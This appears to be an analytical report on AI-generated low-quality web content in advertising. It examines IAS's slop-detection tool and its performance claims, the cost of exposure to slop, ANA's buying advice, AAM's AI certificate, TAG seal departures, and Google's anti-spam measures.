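IAS sells a tool that scores pages for low-quality AI text. It became generally available on 29 May 2026, after testing that began in April. Advertisers can use it before the auction to stop the buying platform from bidding on pages with bad scores, or afterwards to see where their ads ran and block such pages in future. According to PPC Land's *IAS makes AI slop avoidance generally available with hard performance data* (2026), its main advantage over a fixed list is that it scores content in near real time. It could therefore catch a site that opened yesterday, as well as some of the 12% of slop that MFA lists miss.

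The IAS tool looks for repetitive formatting, patterns typical of chatbot text, and placeholder material, according to PPC Land's *IAS opens beta for tool that blocks low quality AI content* (2026). An operator who uses a newer model and tidies up the template may leave few of these signs, and He and Govindan's free detector already fails on text from the newest models.

The tool covers only English text on websites. That leaves out the 15,000 French sites that Jean-Marc Manach counted, as well as mobile apps and social media, where TAG believes slop is growing fastest. DoubleVerify's rival tool also covered only English when it started in December 2024. IAS plans to cover more formats but has set no dates.

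### The Integral Ad Science results

IAS's *Cut the AI Slop* reports that impressions on pages IAS did not classify as low-quality AI content had a 49% higher success rate, and that each success cost 24% less. These figures are based on more than a billion impressions from 14 to 17 May. The success rate is clicks and conversions combined, divided by impressions. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other action that the advertiser wants.

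Clicks are usually much more common than conversions, so they can make up most of a total that counts both. Suppose 100,000 impressions on slop pages produce 100 clicks and 4 purchases, while the same number on other pages produce 153 clicks and 2 purchases. The other pages have a 49% higher success rate (155 successes against 104) but only half the purchases. The real figures may be very different. Pierce writes that "quality sites" have a 91% higher conversion rate than slop sites, which suggests that conversions are higher too, but he doesn't explain how IAS measured the rate.

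The more serious problem is the comparison between the two groups. PPC Land points out that it was not a controlled test, and that IAS did not say how it formed the groups or whether the ads, targeting and bid prices were the same in both.

For example, many advertisers show some of their ads to people who recently visited their online shop. Suppose 0.4% of those impressions succeed, compared with 0.1% of impressions shown to everyone else, regardless of the page. If recent shop visitors account for 20% of impressions on slop and 46% on other pages, the success rates are 0.16% and 0.238%. The rate on other pages is 49% higher only because a larger share of their impressions went to recent shop visitors.

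With a billion impressions, the result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect this kind of bias. The bias could also work against IAS's conclusion. Accidental clicks on crowded slop pages would count as successes, so the real difference in sales could be larger than 49%. The data also cover only four days, from a Thursday to a Sunday, and people may take weeks to decide on a purchase.

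IAS's two percentages also allow a price comparison. The cost per success is the cost per impression divided by the success rate, so if both percentages compare the same groups, an impression on other pages cost 1.49 × 0.76 = 1.13 times as much as one on slop, making slop about 12% cheaper. TAG's figures instead imply that slop's CPM was about 19% higher than that of clean inventory, if both were equally measurable.

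IAS and TAG studied different impressions and used different classifiers, and either average could depend heavily on a few large campaigns. Still, because their results disagree, advertisers can't assume that impressions on slop pages cost less, or more, than those on clean pages. If the 49% difference in success rates applied at TAG's prices, each success would cost 44% less on clean pages, instead of 24% less.

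To determine whether its tool affects sales per dollar, IAS could turn it on for a random half of the people in a campaign and compare the two halves. The comparison would also capture the effect of any good pages the tool blocked by mistake.

### What avoiding slop is worth

Even if slop causes the whole 24% difference in cost, avoiding it saves 24% only on the money that now goes to slop. An advertiser that spends $24 of every $1,000 on slop would save $5.76, or about 0.6% of its web budget. The table shows the saving at different levels of exposure, assuming that the tool catches all slop and blocks nothing else. The last column shows the highest fee worth paying per thousand impressions at the Benchmark's overall CPM of $4.42. The lower amount assumes IAS's 24%, and the higher assumes that ads on slop are worthless.

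| Advertiser | Share spent on slop | Saving per $1,000 at IAS's 24% | Saving per $1,000 if ads on slop are worthless | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed in the study | 0.11% | $0.26 | $1.10 | 0.1 to 0.5 cents |
| Mobian's average | 1.3% | $3.12 | $13.00 | 1.4 to 5.7 cents |
| DeepSee's average | 2.4% | $5.76 | $24.00 | 2.5 to 10.6 cents |
| Most exposed in the study | 13.84% | $33.22 | $138.40 | 15 to 61 cents |

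EMARKETER says AI-content detection and quality scoring could become a new category of spending. For the advertisers least exposed to slop, almost any fee would exceed the saving. It makes sense to run a detection tool for a month without blocking anything, and to pay for blocking only if the share of slop is high. An advertiser may also want to avoid slop to protect its reputation or to avoid funding it, and the table doesn't include the value of either.

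### Whether buying from fewer sites helps

ANA recommends concentrating spending on fewer sites. The better-performing half of the Benchmark's advertisers used about half as many domains and apps as the weaker half, but its exposure to MFA sites was only slightly lower (2.0% against 2.4%), even after the adjustment for fees and other losses.

This is partly because ANA splits advertisers into halves by the share of their spending that reaches "true" impressions. The better half leads by 21.9 percentage points. Of that lead, 13.3 points come from fewer unmeasurable impressions, 6.7 from better viewability and 2.4 from lower fees, while MFA sites and invalid traffic slightly reduce it. Shorter site lists therefore go with better measurement and viewability, but only weakly with avoiding MFA sites.

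An advertiser can also rank well while buying slop. A viewable, measurable impression on a slop page that isn't classed as made-for-advertising (MFA) counts as "true" and raises the advertiser's ranking.

Comparing two existing groups can't show that cutting sites caused the better half's results, though ANA describes that half's practices as "deliberate choices". The figures include connected television, so a company that buys mostly television could have a short list and good viewability without choosing its websites more carefully than others do.

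ANA also says the better half of advertisers used more curated deals, but private marketplaces received 61.1% of that half's spending and 62.2% of the weaker half's. Curated deals may be a narrower category than private marketplaces, but buying privately clearly isn't enough to put an advertiser in the better half.

Cutting unknown domains would reduce an advertiser's share of slop, but cutting half of its sites at random would leave the expected share unchanged. Even the shorter list of 32,998 sites is too long to check by hand, since two minutes per site would take about 1,100 hours. ANA plans separate research reports on subjects including MFA and AI slop. It could test its advice there by reporting the share of slop for advertisers grouped by how many websites they use.

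### What the AAM certificate tests

For publishers, the study recommends AAM's certificate by name. AAM assesses a publisher in eight areas: policies, disclosure, rights, human oversight, bias, privacy, training and risk management. The publisher fills in a checklist and sends supporting documents. If AAM finds gaps, it explains how to fix them and gives the publisher time to do so. AAM publicly names only the companies that pass and reviews them every year.

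Most of the evidence is documents, such as the publisher's AI policy, licensing agreements, training programme and the job description of the person responsible for AI disclosure. AAM also checks a sample of AI-generated content for the required labels. Publishers must label text that comes entirely from AI prompts with limited human editing, but they don't need to label research or editing help that leaves the meaning unchanged.

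The programme requires human oversight of production and publication, so a fully automated content farm should fail. But none of the eight headings covers originality or value to readers, which are central to TAG's definition of slop. A publisher could meet the requirements with a written policy, a responsible editor and clear labels, and still publish unoriginal articles of little value to readers. A careful blogger without formal policies would have trouble passing.

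Certification may still change what a publisher does. On 9 September 2026, *Editor & Publisher*, a magazine about the news business, became the first publisher to earn the certificate. Its editor-in-chief, Gretchen Peck, told AAM (2026) that the process examined how the magazine's practices "really worked" and led to some refinements. This is one publisher's account, in AAM's own announcement, so it isn't much evidence about the programme's effects.

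No publisher had the certificate when the study recommended it in July, so advertisers couldn't have used it to choose sites. According to PPC Land, IAS was the first company of any kind to receive it, in July 2025. AAM announced in *Alliance for Audited Media Expands Ethical AI Certification as a Member Benefit* (April 2026) that the programme was open to all publishers as part of AAM membership. Members therefore pay no extra fee, but a small site that doesn't belong to AAM would have to join first.

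Until many good publishers have the certificate, buyers can infer almost nothing about a site from its lack of one. Disclosure has a similar limitation, because labels can somewhat reduce trust in honest publishers, and slop sites have little reason to use them.

### Google and The Trade Desk leave TAG's certification

TAG runs a certification programme, which lost two of its best-known participants shortly before the slop study appeared. PPC Land's *Trustworthy Accountability Group* lists four TAG seals, covering fraud, malicious ads, brand safety and transparency. Each seal applies to a company's operations in a market, not to a particular product. Some companies can certify themselves, but independent auditors checked 74% of the seals in 2026.

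In June 2026 Adweek reported that Google and The Trade Desk, a large independent buying platform, had let their TAG seals lapse and did not intend to renew them. Google had held three of the seals and The Trade Desk had held all four. According to PPC Land's *Publicis and The Trade Desk make up as ad tech's trust layer cracks* (2026), both companies said that TAG's fraud and brand-safety requirements overlapped heavily with their accreditations from the Media Rating Council. The Trade Desk added that its internal controls already exceeded some of TAG's thresholds. Both companies remain members of TAG.

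Mike Zaneis, TAG's chief executive, called Google's assessment "absolutely correct" and described the departures as part of ordinary attrition of 5% to 10%. The totals roughly fit that range. TAG (2026) awarded 307 seals to 196 companies, down from 326 seals and 207 companies in 2025, a fall of about 6% in seals and 5% in companies. But these are net figures, and this was the first net decline since 2018. In earlier years, new companies had made up for those that left. Google and The Trade Desk account for seven seals between them, which would be more than a third of the net loss if the March total already excludes them.

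A count of seals also gives a small ad company the same weight as Google. Procter & Gamble's 2017 demand for the fraud seal had pushed much of the industry to get one, and the programme probably lost more influence when the company confirmed that it no longer requires the seal. Anonymous executives told Adweek that the seals had become performative.

The departures have little direct effect on slop. The fraud seal requires companies to filter all their transactions for invalid traffic, and slop had only 0.05% of that. A company could therefore meet the requirement and still buy or sell a lot of slop. TAG's revised guidelines of July 2026 added requirements on connected-television apps, AI crawlers and seller identification, but no test of content. But if TAG later created a standard for slop, it would reach fewer ads without the two platforms.

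### What Google has done since July

Google's recent measures mostly concern search. Its policy on "scaled content abuse" prohibits producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether AI, people or both wrote them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*). Website owners and search specialists reported that an update to Google's spam filters in August 2026 mainly caught mass-produced AI pages (Montti, 2026, *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*). Another update followed in September. By October, Google was telling site owners to have people check AI content, including page titles and image descriptions, before publishing it (Rijo, 2026, *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*).

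A lower search ranking hurts operators who depend on free search traffic, probably including many outside the MFA lists, but it does little to those who buy visitors from social networks. Google's control over advertising matters more for the sites that buy visitors. Rijo (2026), in *Policy center*, reports that Google removed ads from 480 million pages in 2025. That total covers every kind of policy violation, so it doesn't show how much slop lost its ads or how much Google still funds.

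Google researchers have also described SAFE, a system in which four AI agents investigate networks of slop channels on YouTube and judge related channels together. The three-page paper contains no test results (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*), and the system is for YouTube, not the open web.
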